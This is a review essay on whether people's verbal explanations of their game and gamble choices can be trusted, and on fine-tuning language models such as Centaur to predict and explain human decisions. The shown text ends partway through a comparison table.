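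The model sorted stretches of play by the player's purpose, which could be pursuing a goal, gathering information or both. People pursued a goal in 47% of their actions, gathered information in 9% and did both in 28%. Without the players' speech, it would often be impossible to tell these purposes apart, since a player who pushes a block against a wall five times may be testing an idea or may be sure that it will work.

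Players can be wrong about a rule, follow a plan that fails or press something they didn't mean to. These three kinds of error correspond closely to the false beliefs, decision processes and slips in the kitchen game. One player believed that a shape had to enter another before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough and took back the earlier explanation. Another clicked just outside a button, noticed that nothing had happened and moved the pointer. Someone reading the record of moves could easily mistake that stray click for an experiment.

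The table compares the human plays with 119 successful plays by language-model agents that had extra software for memory and planning.

| | People (144 plays) | Language-model agents (119 plays) |
|---|---|---|
| Plays with a rough description of a rule, without exact details | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Plays with a comparison to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information gathering: exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
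| Information gathering: testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Wrong conclusions about rules (later corrected) | 15 (11) | 593 (451) |
| Failed attempts at a goal (later recovered) | 1,002 (916) | 822 (728) |
| Slips (later corrected) | 136 (134) | 7 (6) |

People were more willing than the agents to try things just to see what happened, and they often relied on a rough idea of a rule. One player knew that an enemy followed the player's path, but not how far behind, and planned to lead it on a detour. An agent described another enemy's route by five exact row numbers and a cycle of eight moves. The difference in exploration may be smaller than it looks, though, because another 35.5% of the agents' information gathering mixed several purposes, compared with 0.1% of people's.

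The table's figures for wrong conclusions are the least comparable between agents and people. As Liu and colleagues point out, agents write out their ideas in notes and code, where a mistake is easy to find, while a person may hold a wrong idea for several minutes without mentioning it. The difference in the table therefore doesn't show that agents misunderstand rules about 50 times as often as people.

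The human dataset also contains only games that the player finished. Participants who gave up or ran out of time contributed neither that game nor any later ones, and those who failed the practice game contributed none. If all 64 participants had finished three games each, there would be 192 trajectories instead of 144. The missing games probably include many in which someone held on to a wrong idea until the end. People in the dataset recovered from 91% of their failed attempts, and a model trained on it could predict that everyone recovers as often. An artificial partner that relied on this prediction might not help a player who was stuck.

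Because GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, the researchers checked samples by hand. All 30 rule triggers they checked were correct, as were all 30 purpose labels and 97 of 100 judgements about when someone understood a rule. They give no accuracy figure for the error labels. The results are good, but samples of 30 are small. If 5% of all the purpose labels were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still contain no mistakes about one time in five.

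Checking a model's labels also can't reveal the discoveries it failed to label. The dataset has evidence that people understood 78% of the rules they could have encountered, but we can't tell how many of the rest they understood without saying so. Two setups of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much understanding can go unrecorded. With the standard setup, the model finished 12 of the 25 games, and its records contained evidence that it understood 77.5% of the rules it could have encountered. With a setup that preserved more of its reasoning between steps, it finished all 25, but the published records contained such evidence for only 41.2% of the rules.

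## Whether players' explanations can be trusted

Even a complete recording of what players said is only as accurate as their knowledge of their own reasons. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how good that knowledge is. Sceptics think people mostly guess why they did something, while defenders think the accuracy of people's explanations depends on what the researcher asks and when.

### Reasons that sound right

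The best-known case for doubting people's explanations of their choices is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause for a choice of that kind and reporting it as their own, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

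In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answer rose in frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they left out the influence of the word pairs.

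Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew was useless, and all of them said this was the hint that had helped.

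Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. This is the most worrying example for research on generosity, because a player in a kitchen with several chefs might likewise leave somebody else to help and sincerely blame a lack of time.

People who only read a description of these experiments named much the same causes as the participants had, and made the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants have no special access to the causes of their behaviour. They thought an explanation would be correct when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. A chef who gives the other chef's long walk as the reason for a choice may therefore be right, but a stranger would have suggested the same reason.

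The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one study, about judging a job applicant, found clear evidence that people knew something about how they made their judgements. The stockings study shows an effect only across the whole group. A shopper who would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay was correct to say its position didn't matter, and nobody can tell which shoppers those were.

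### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

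Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when it included people who said later that they had noticed something. Even participants who had unlimited time and saw faces that looked little alike noticed at most 27% of the swaps when they happened.

The other participants explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and the ordinary ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the face they had rejected had. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

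Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap and been afraid to mention it. The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers choose a jam or tea, then secretly switched it before they sampled it again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

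These experiments don't show that people's explanations of their real choices are false. Someone holding the wrong photograph can explain the choice by looking for something attractive in it, and the same kind of explanation might be accurate for the photograph they did choose. But if people give true and invented reasons with equal confidence and detail, neither a researcher nor a language model that has only the transcript can use those qualities to tell them apart.

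Researchers could adapt the trick to a game. After a kitchen round, they could show a player an altered replay in which an onion the player put in the pot goes to the bridge instead, then ask the player to explain the move. The share of players who explain a gift they never made would give some idea of how far to trust explanations collected from replays.

### Reporting a thought and explaining a move

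Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the sceptics had mostly asked people for information they never had. In their theory, people can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings has no memory of its influence, and so has to work out an answer when asked "why did you choose these?"

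Ericsson and Simon divide verbal reports into three levels. Level 1 is saying words that are already in the speaker's head, such as the digits in mental arithmetic. Level 2 is putting thoughts that aren't already verbal into words, such as a mental picture of the route to the stove. Level 3 requires extra thinking, either to pick out certain kinds of thought or to produce an explanation. They expected only Level 3 to change how people think.

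In this defence, Ericsson and Simon concede that people's motives and reasons may not be directly available to them, "or even at all". They also note that frequently repeated steps become automatic and leave little to report. Both sides therefore agree that asking people why they acted is riskier than recording what they were thinking.

By this standard, the Game of 24 players gave the most trustworthy kind of report, because they only spoke while calculating. Frogger players, who had to justify every move, gave Level 3 reports. ByteDance's players, who had to pick out the key moments to comment on, probably did too. MindCraft players who had to say what their partner knew may not have thought about it until they were asked.

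Ericsson and Simon also suggest how to judge whether an answer comes from memory. A player who is asked whether they had a plan can say yes without remembering one. If the player immediately names a plan that fits the game and the moves that followed, they are more likely to be remembering it.

### Whether speaking changes the play

A later analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, supports the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. That improvement is as much of a problem as a decline would be for a researcher who wants to know how people normally play. Thinking aloud, describing and explaining all made people slower.

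Thinking aloud can raise accuracy on some tasks and lower it on others, leaving an average effect near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of task, some silently and some while thinking aloud. Speaking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students worked out which of two gambles paid more on average, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Across all four tasks, speaking made no significant difference to accuracy.

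By Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should have caused little trouble with the gambles and more with a set of visual puzzles, where people have to turn pictures into words. Yet the puzzles were the only task with no significant change in accuracy or speed. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Russo and colleagues suggest that students who knew someone would hear their mistakes did the tedious multiplication instead of taking shortcuts. They recommend always comparing people who think aloud with a silent group, because researchers can't yet predict from theory which tasks thinking aloud will affect.

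They also asked students to recall their thoughts after solving a problem. With only their answer in front of them, students made 25% to 74% fewer statements than when thinking aloud, depending on the task. With the original addition problem in front of them, they made more, an average of 13.3 statements compared with 10.1. Some of the extra statements were probably new calculations that students mistook for memories. Similarly, a replay may remind players of their reasons but also give them material to construct new ones.

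### How well people know what they care about

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's descriptions of their choices with the choices they made. In the first two studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers separately estimated those weights from the choices.

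The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Around half of these participants had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. In a third study, where participants chose between real films and knew they would have to watch the trailer of one of their choices, the average was 0.57.

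Participants knew less about how they had turned the weights into a decision. The researchers described three common shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature, and asked them which they had used. Between 35% and 47% gave a fully correct answer, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were just drawing conclusions from their own behaviour by showing each participant's choices to another person, who was paid for accuracy. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence against the claim that people know no more about their choices than a stranger who has seen them. The result for homes would also have surprised most specialists, since only three of the 147 decision scientists who predicted it expected a correlation as high as 0.80,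 and the average prediction was 0.44.

The finding is compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson observed. In the homes studies, participants could see the important features, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The form asked about nine features but not about other possible influences, such as which home appeared on the left. People may know how they weighed the considerations in front of them and still miss an influence they never thought about.

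Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire, including those about introspection, predicted who would be accurate. So a researcher can't select reliable players by asking them how well they know themselves.

### When the reasons match the choice

If players' explanations are sometimes right, researchers can test them against what the players did. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) did this in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, with 86 people in Berlin who each made 20 choices between two lotteries. After each choice, participants wrote how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words.

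The researchers had prepared a list of 47 possible reasons, each with a formula that shows which lottery it favours. One reason favours the lottery with the bigger top prize, and another favours the one with the better worst outcome. For each report, the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the person had used each reason. The researchers kept the reasons that scored at least 80, usually about seven per report, and counted each as a vote for the lottery it favoured. The lottery with the most votes was the one the person had chosen in 95% of cases.

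The result shows that the model can interpret the reports well, but a reason can match a choice without having caused it. Suppose the choice is between a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000, which are worth the same on average. Someone picks the €6,000 lottery because it comes first, then writes that the prize is much bigger and the odds hardly differ. The model finds that the writer cared about the top prize and largely ignored the odds. Both reasons favour the €6,000 lottery, so the method counts a match, even though the person picked it only because it came first.

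Participants wrote their reports after choosing, so anyone who made up a reason would naturally pick one that fitted the choice. The people in the face experiment would have done very well on this test, since their reasons suited the photograph they were holding even when it was the wrong one. The vote also requires only that most of the identified reasons support the choice. If only one of seven reasons caused the choice and the other six happened to support it, the score would be the same as if all seven had caused it.

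The wording of a report can reveal the choice as well. The researchers told the model to ignore statements such as "I chose A", but people describe the option they chose differently from the one they rejected. A program that used only a numerical summary of the text, without identifying any reasons, correctly predicted 84% of choices.

Fuławka and colleagues ran a more demanding test on choices whose reports they had set aside. They counted how often each reason appeared in the other reports and used those counts to predict the held-out choices. They compared these predictions with ones that ignored the reports and used every reason consistent with people's past choices. The predictions based on reports were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate and concentrated on fewer reasons, effectively about 25 instead of 40. This suggests that the reports helped to rule out reasons that fit past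 choices only by coincidence.

The results are less encouraging for understanding a particular player, because the reasons people gave depended much more on the problem than on the person. Predictions based on the reasons a person usually gave were right 65.1% of the time, no better than predictions based on everyone's reasons combined. Using the reasons people gave for the specific lottery problem raised accuracy to 76.3%. That was slightly better than prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, but no better than predictions based on past choices.

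Changing the game would be a better test of cause. If a player says they gave away an onion because the other chef had a long walk, the researcher could move the onions closer to that chef. If the player still gives onions away just as often, they probably had a different reason, or at least an additional one.

### Searching for cognitive models with and without speech

A language model can propose a cognitive model based on what players say. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025) paired 44,038 transcripts with lottery choices and found that the words predicted choices better than classic cognitive models did. Prediction alone doesn't show how a person decided, because the person may have announced the choice just before making it.

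*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether speech changes the type of explanation a search finds. The researchers used records of 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 lottery choices. For each person, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote small programs that might describe how the person decided. The researchers tested each program on 10 choices the model hadn't seen, then asked the model to improve on the best program so far. They ran the search 10 times with the choices alone and 10 times with the person's words as well, and kept the best program from each set.

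Adding the words improved the score on the 10 choices for 43 of the 72 participants (59.7%). The score rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. If the words made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 29 would still occur about one time in eight. The average improvement was much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), so the gains must have been larger than the losses.

For 69.4% of participants, the best program was also of a different type. Some programs compare the two lotteries directly, some first combine each lottery's prizes and probabilities into an overall value, and some apply rules such as "if there is a sure gain, take it". When the words were included, programs that calculated an overall value for each lottery replaced 57% of those that compared the lotteries directly.

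Xie and colleagues conclude that speech can reveal mechanisms that choices alone can't. They may be right, but their short paper reports no comparison with unrelated text. Any extra text might lead a model to write a wider variety of programs, just as explanations from the wrong puzzle affected the moves in Parfenova's chess experiment. The search keeps whichever program does best on the same 10 choices that the researchers use for the final score, so a wider variety makes it more likely that some program fits them by chance. Giving the model another participant's transcript would show how much of the improvement comes from the person's own thoughts.

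The paper also doesn't report how often the best program changes type when the search is repeated on the same data. If the three types were equally common and the search picked among them at random, two searches would disagree 67% of the time, so a figure of 69.4% means little without the rate for repeated searches. Everyone in the dataset was also thinking aloud. This may have made them calculate more carefully, as it may have in Russo and colleagues' gambles, so even the programs based on choices alone might not describe people who choose silently.

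### What players can report in a fast game

The studies by Fuławka and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues both used lotteries rather than rich games. Someone choosing a lottery can see every prize and probability, has no partner and faces no 60-second deadline. Because false beliefs and kindness have little role in such choices, these tests mainly show whether explanations can distinguish ways of weighing the same prizes and probabilities. TU Dresden's *New TUD study* (2026) quotes Fuławka as saying that explanations may be especially valuable in more complex decisions, including social dilemmas. That seems plausible for a public-goods game in which players can take their time, but less so for a hurried round of the kitchen game.

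During fast play, what players say aloud should be most useful for learning the beliefs they are currently acting on. A player can say "He's out of onions" in a second, and the researcher can check it against the state of the kitchen. Players are less likely to mention beliefs they take for granted. Someone who thinks the two scores are added together has little reason to say so, because to them it is as obvious as soup needing onions.

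Immediate goals, such as finishing one more soup, should also come up in speech. A lasting motive such as kindness may never occur to the player as a separate thought. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people could say afterwards how much weight they gave such a motive, but their participants had little reason to be embarrassed about caring more about a kitchen than a quiet street. A player who says how much they cared about another person may want to look generous.

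Decision processes are the hardest thing for players to report, unless they work through the steps deliberately. Players can say almost nothing about a choice they make from habit, and a player who looks only one move ahead can't describe the threat they missed. Slips are an exception because people often notice them at once, so an immediate "oops" may be better evidence than a full explanation later.

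Applied to the gift of an onion, this gives the following expectations, which are inferences from the research above and not measurements:

| Reason for the gift | While playing | In answer to a question afterwards | How to check it in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the scores are added together | Probably unspoken | Clear, if the question is about scoring | Explain the scoring |
| Hopes for an onion in return | Mentioned if the player is thinking about the swap | Fairly clear, though the player may prefer to sound kind | Announce that there will be no swap |
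| Kindness | Perhaps a remark about the long walk | Often claimed, sometimes wrongly | Change how much the player loses by giving |
| Slip | "Oops" | Clear, unless a replay suggests a purpose | See whether the move recurs in the same situation |
| Habit | Probably unspoken | Likely to be a plausible invention | Move the bridge |

Asking players about many rounds may reveal their motives better than asking about one onion. After a session, the researcher could ask how much the other chef's points mattered compared with the player's own, and compare the answer with the value of w estimated from the moves. If the player claims to care much more than the moves suggest, the player may be exaggerating, or the researcher may have assumed the wrong value for choice consistency, β. A few more rounds that vary how many points the player loses by giving would help show which is true.

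## Training models on play and testing what they have learned

The parameters w and β describe one player in one game. Some researchers have instead trained large language models on the choices of thousands of people, hoping that one model can predict what people do in many different experiments. The simpler of their two main methods trains the model to predict each choice directly. The other has the model write out its reasoning first, and rewards reasoning that ends in a correct prediction.

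### Predicting the next choice

The best-known model trained on prediction alone is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which slot machine pays best.

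Each document in Psych-101 contains one person's whole session in order: the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they got for it. Double angle brackets mark the person's choices. If the kitchen game were in the collection, a line might describe how the other chef has no onion and "you" press B to put yours on the bridge.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters as they were and added a small number of new ones, called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the original network turns an input X into XW, the adapted layer computes

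XW + αXL₁L₂

W is the original matrix, which stays fixed. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, two narrow matrices that adjust the output, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The new parameters amount to 0.15% of the original ones, and training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

As the model reads a session, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Where the person made a choice, the training program computes a loss:

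loss = −log P(the choice the person made)

The loss is zero if the model gave a probability of 1 to the choice the person made, and it grows as that probability falls. The program ignores the model's predictions for all other text. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so without this rule most of the training would go into learning how psychologists word their instructions.

The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10%. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better.

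| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines in place of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also predicted people's choices in six other experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

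The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, though. Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for everyone in an experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, 2025) point out that researchers normally fit such models to each person. Centaur could adjust to a person by reading the earlier part of their session. In the three-machine game, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-machine game, and its loss was barely below the 1.10 that guessing would give.

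### Rewarding reasoning that predicts

Centaur predicts a choice without giving a reason for it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict choices and explain them. Their paper, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their data cover more than 14,000 choices between two gambles and include the share of people who picked each gamble. In one choice, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. About 71% of people chose B.

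The model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, reads the problem, writes out its reasoning and predicts the two shares. Its main reward is

R = 1 − |predicted share for B − actual share for B|

A prediction of 60% for the example would earn a reward of 0.89. The reward is zero if the two predicted shares don't add up to 100%. The model can add 0.25 for giving exactly one prediction in the required form and another 0.25 for putting it after the reasoning. For each problem, the model writes 12 answers, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average of the 12. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely.

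For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained the same model in two ways that involved no reasoning. They tested all three versions on 1,462 problems kept out of training.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.0694 | 26 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12 |
| Centaur-style training | 0.0155 | 12 |
| Reward for correct predictions after reasoning | 0.0148 | 12 |
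| Prospect theory with a neural network added | 0.0204 | 14 |
| Best earlier neural network for gambles | 0.0113 | 11 |

The differences in accuracy between the three training methods are small enough to be due to chance, so writing an explanation did not make the model less accurate, although training it to do so took much more computing.

The team tested the quality of the explanations in several ways. When the untrained model was given the trained model's reasoning without the final prediction, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model had to use the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the written reasoning. But the researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end, so a sentence such as "most people will prefer B" could remain in the reasoning and reveal much of the answer.

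Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, also compared the model's reasoning from before and after training. They found the trained model's version more reasonable 61.5% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

The model's explanations evidently respond to patterns in the data and don't just repeat textbook psychology. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers made up the choices, so they knew the right explanation. When the invented choosers preferred whichever gamble had fewer possible outcomes, the model began to write about simplicity and complexity. When the share choosing each gamble was random, the model predicted 50% every time and its reasoning turned into gibberish.

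The method also needs a capable model to start with. A smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, never learned to work out what the gambles were worth on average, and its predictions were significantly worse with this method than with the other two kinds of training. With those, it predicted people's choices about as well as Qwen did, so a model can predict well without being able to explain its predictions.

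### Right prediction, wrong reason

The reward depends on the predicted number and the format, so two explanations that lead to the same number get the same reward even if one is false. This happened in another of the team's experiments, where the invented choosers always took the gamble that was worth more on average, regardless of risk. The model quickly learned to predict their choices, but it still sometimes mentioned risk aversion. Zhu and colleagues suspect this was because its instructions still said the choices came from people.

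With real people, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so such an error would be much harder to find. The reasoning that helps to predict a choice can also differ from the reasoning that led to it. The researchers told the model to act as a psychological theorist and estimate how many people would choose each option. A theorist might sensibly work out that option B is worth $31.70 on average, but that doesn't show that anyone who chose B did the multiplication.

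Average value and risk aversion were the most common ideas in the model's reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. That may be right, but the count shows which ideas helped the model predict people's choices, and people may not have used those ideas themselves.

The prediction is also about a group. Some of the 71% may have compared averages, others may have liked the thought of winning $92, and a few may have pressed the wrong key, so one explanation wouldn't be true of all of them. If people had a reason that no psychologist has written about, the training would probably miss it. Zhu and colleagues think the training mostly brings out theories the model has already read, so a model trained before prospect theory existed would be unlikely to invent it.

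### Whether Centaur models the mind

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) go further in *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of Centaur, and deny that predicting choices amounts to modelling cognition. They argue that a theory of the mind has to describe the mechanism that produces behaviour, and that doing so rules some behaviour out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur rules out neither, because it would have learned these patterns equally well if people's records had contained them, so its success with the real records is weak evidence of how the mind works. Orr and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

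Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and gave reaction times no human could match. Such limits matter in a game because a chef who forgets that the other chef has run out of onions will act on a false belief, which a model that never forgets could not form.

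Supporters can answer that a model may help researchers find explanations even if it does not explain behaviour itself. Binz and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product good or bad. The researchers used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a measure that penalises poor fit and complexity, where lower is better, this strategy written as a formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

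The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not. In all of them, people chose a product that a more reliable expert liked, even though it had fewer good ratings. When the researchers changed the formula to weigh both considerations together, it scored 71.7. The new formula predicts as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The researchers appear to have scored it on the same choices they used to revise it, so new data would be a better test.

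Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, recommend this modest use. They think models like Centaur explain nothing about how people choose, but can estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. A psychologist can then see how much a theory leaves unexplained. Orr and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to this use, which doesn't require the model to have a human-like mechanism.

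### What happens when the instructions change

Even as a tool, Centaur is useful only if it bases its predictions on what the person was responding to. People's choices often follow simple patterns, such as repeating the last choice, and a model can exploit these without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat cognitive models even when the text described no task. In other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models once the researchers removed the person's earlier choices.

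Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one of them, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens by pressing I to plant a tree or J to reject it. The researchers tested three changes to the text: removing the instructions but keeping the record of play, removing everything except the key presses, and replacing the instructions with an order to output J every time, regardless of the rest of the text.

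Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

The result with key presses alone is the strongest evidence for this, because there was no task left to understand. The other two results are less clear. The record of play still included most of the information about the task, for example that rejecting a tree earned nothing and that planting it would have earned 50 points. In the test with the instruction to press J, the record came from people who had never received that instruction and had pressed both keys. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do next, and if the person has ignored an instruction 20 times, the best prediction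 is that they will ignore it again. A fairer test would look only at the first choice in each session, when the model has the instruction but no record that contradicts it.

Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted best with the original text in every comparison, so it makes some use of the context. Results from Oh and Gobet support this. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced what people had seen and the results of their choices with generic placeholders. The models still had the order of events and every earlier choice, but they lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. That is hard to explain if they had learned only sequences of choices. But missing information alone should only reduce a model to chance, so the unfamiliar placeholders probably also misled the models.

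Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026). In their original paper, they expected a hostile reception. They cited an old warning that any unified model of the mind would provoke an "attack of the killer bees" from established fields, and offered Centaur's wins over many specialised models as the answer. Those wins don't settle whether Centaur understands instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof to its supporters, which seems fair.

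### Predicting a player and playing like one

A model that predicts people well may still behave unlike them when it plays on its own. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often until halfway through, when the odds reverse without warning. The player notices after a few losses and switches for good. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch machines when it plays by itself.

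Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this game by feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly when the odds reversed, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. Llama, which had not been trained on human choices, predicted less accurately but switched more convincingly. The comparison data came from a simple simulated learner rather than from people, though people are known to switch in such games.

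In another game, people try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play from Centaur on the same game, because its average winnings were close to people's (54.1 points against 52.8) and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Both findings can be correct, since a model may match people on average and still explore at different times than they do.

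*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using Centaur and similar models in place of people to produce artificial data for new experiments, as long as researchers keep checking the output against held-out human data. For a simulation game, they would need to check whole games as well as single moves.

### Four tests for learned reasons

A model that has learned only people's habits can predict what they usually do in a familiar situation, but one that has learned their reasons should also predict when they will stop doing it. Four tests can help distinguish the two.

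The first test is a new game that involves the same motive. A model that has learned from the kitchen game that certain players are kind should predict that they will send a spare helicopter to someone else's forest fire, even though the new game has no onions or bridge. Centaur has done part of this by predicting choices in several new experiments. But each of its records covers one person in one experiment, so no test has tracked a person's motive from one game to another.

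How new a game is to a model also depends on the model's training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers should examine this data closely before interpreting a fine-tuned model's success. For example, the game with three slot machines was new to Centaur, but Psych-101 contains games with two machines and games with more than three. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on Wisconsin card sorting, in which people must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. They found that it predicted less well than a specialised model and made far more errors than people.

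Oh and Gobet's models had much more difficulty predicting people in new experiments than in familiar ones. On familiar experiments, all 14 predicted people better than the best model not trained on human choices, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat that model, and the larger ones had a clear advantage. The kitchen study's reward functions gave sensible rankings in new layouts, though no people played those layouts.

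The second test is to change the instructions for both the people and the model. If researchers explain the scoring in the kitchen game to half the players, a model that has learned why people share should predict less sharing only among those who had misread the rule. Liu and Ding changed the instructions only for the model, so they had no human behaviour under the new instructions to compare with its predictions.

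The third test changes the game so that the model's stated reason no longer applies. Suppose the model says that people chose option B in the example because B is worth more on average. Researchers could raise the certain payment from $27 to $31.70, which makes the averages equal. If the explanation is right, about half of the players should now choose B. If most still choose it, they probably liked the chance of winning $92. Zhu and colleagues haven't tried this with people. Their experiment with invented choosers comes closest. The model's explanations changed when the cause of the choices changed, but only after the model was retrained on the new data. Doering and colleagues' network passed a version of the test without retraining, but the walkers it studied were simulated.

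The fourth test uses people who were not in the training data. Centaur passed it, and so did Oh and Gobet's models. This is the easiest test for a model that has learned only people's habits, because new participants in the same experiment tend to have the same habits as the old ones. Zhu and colleagues divided their data by problem, so the same people may have contributed to both training and testing. The cognitive models that Xie and colleagues found with the help of speech predicted further choices by the same people.

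| Test | Centaur | Zhu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
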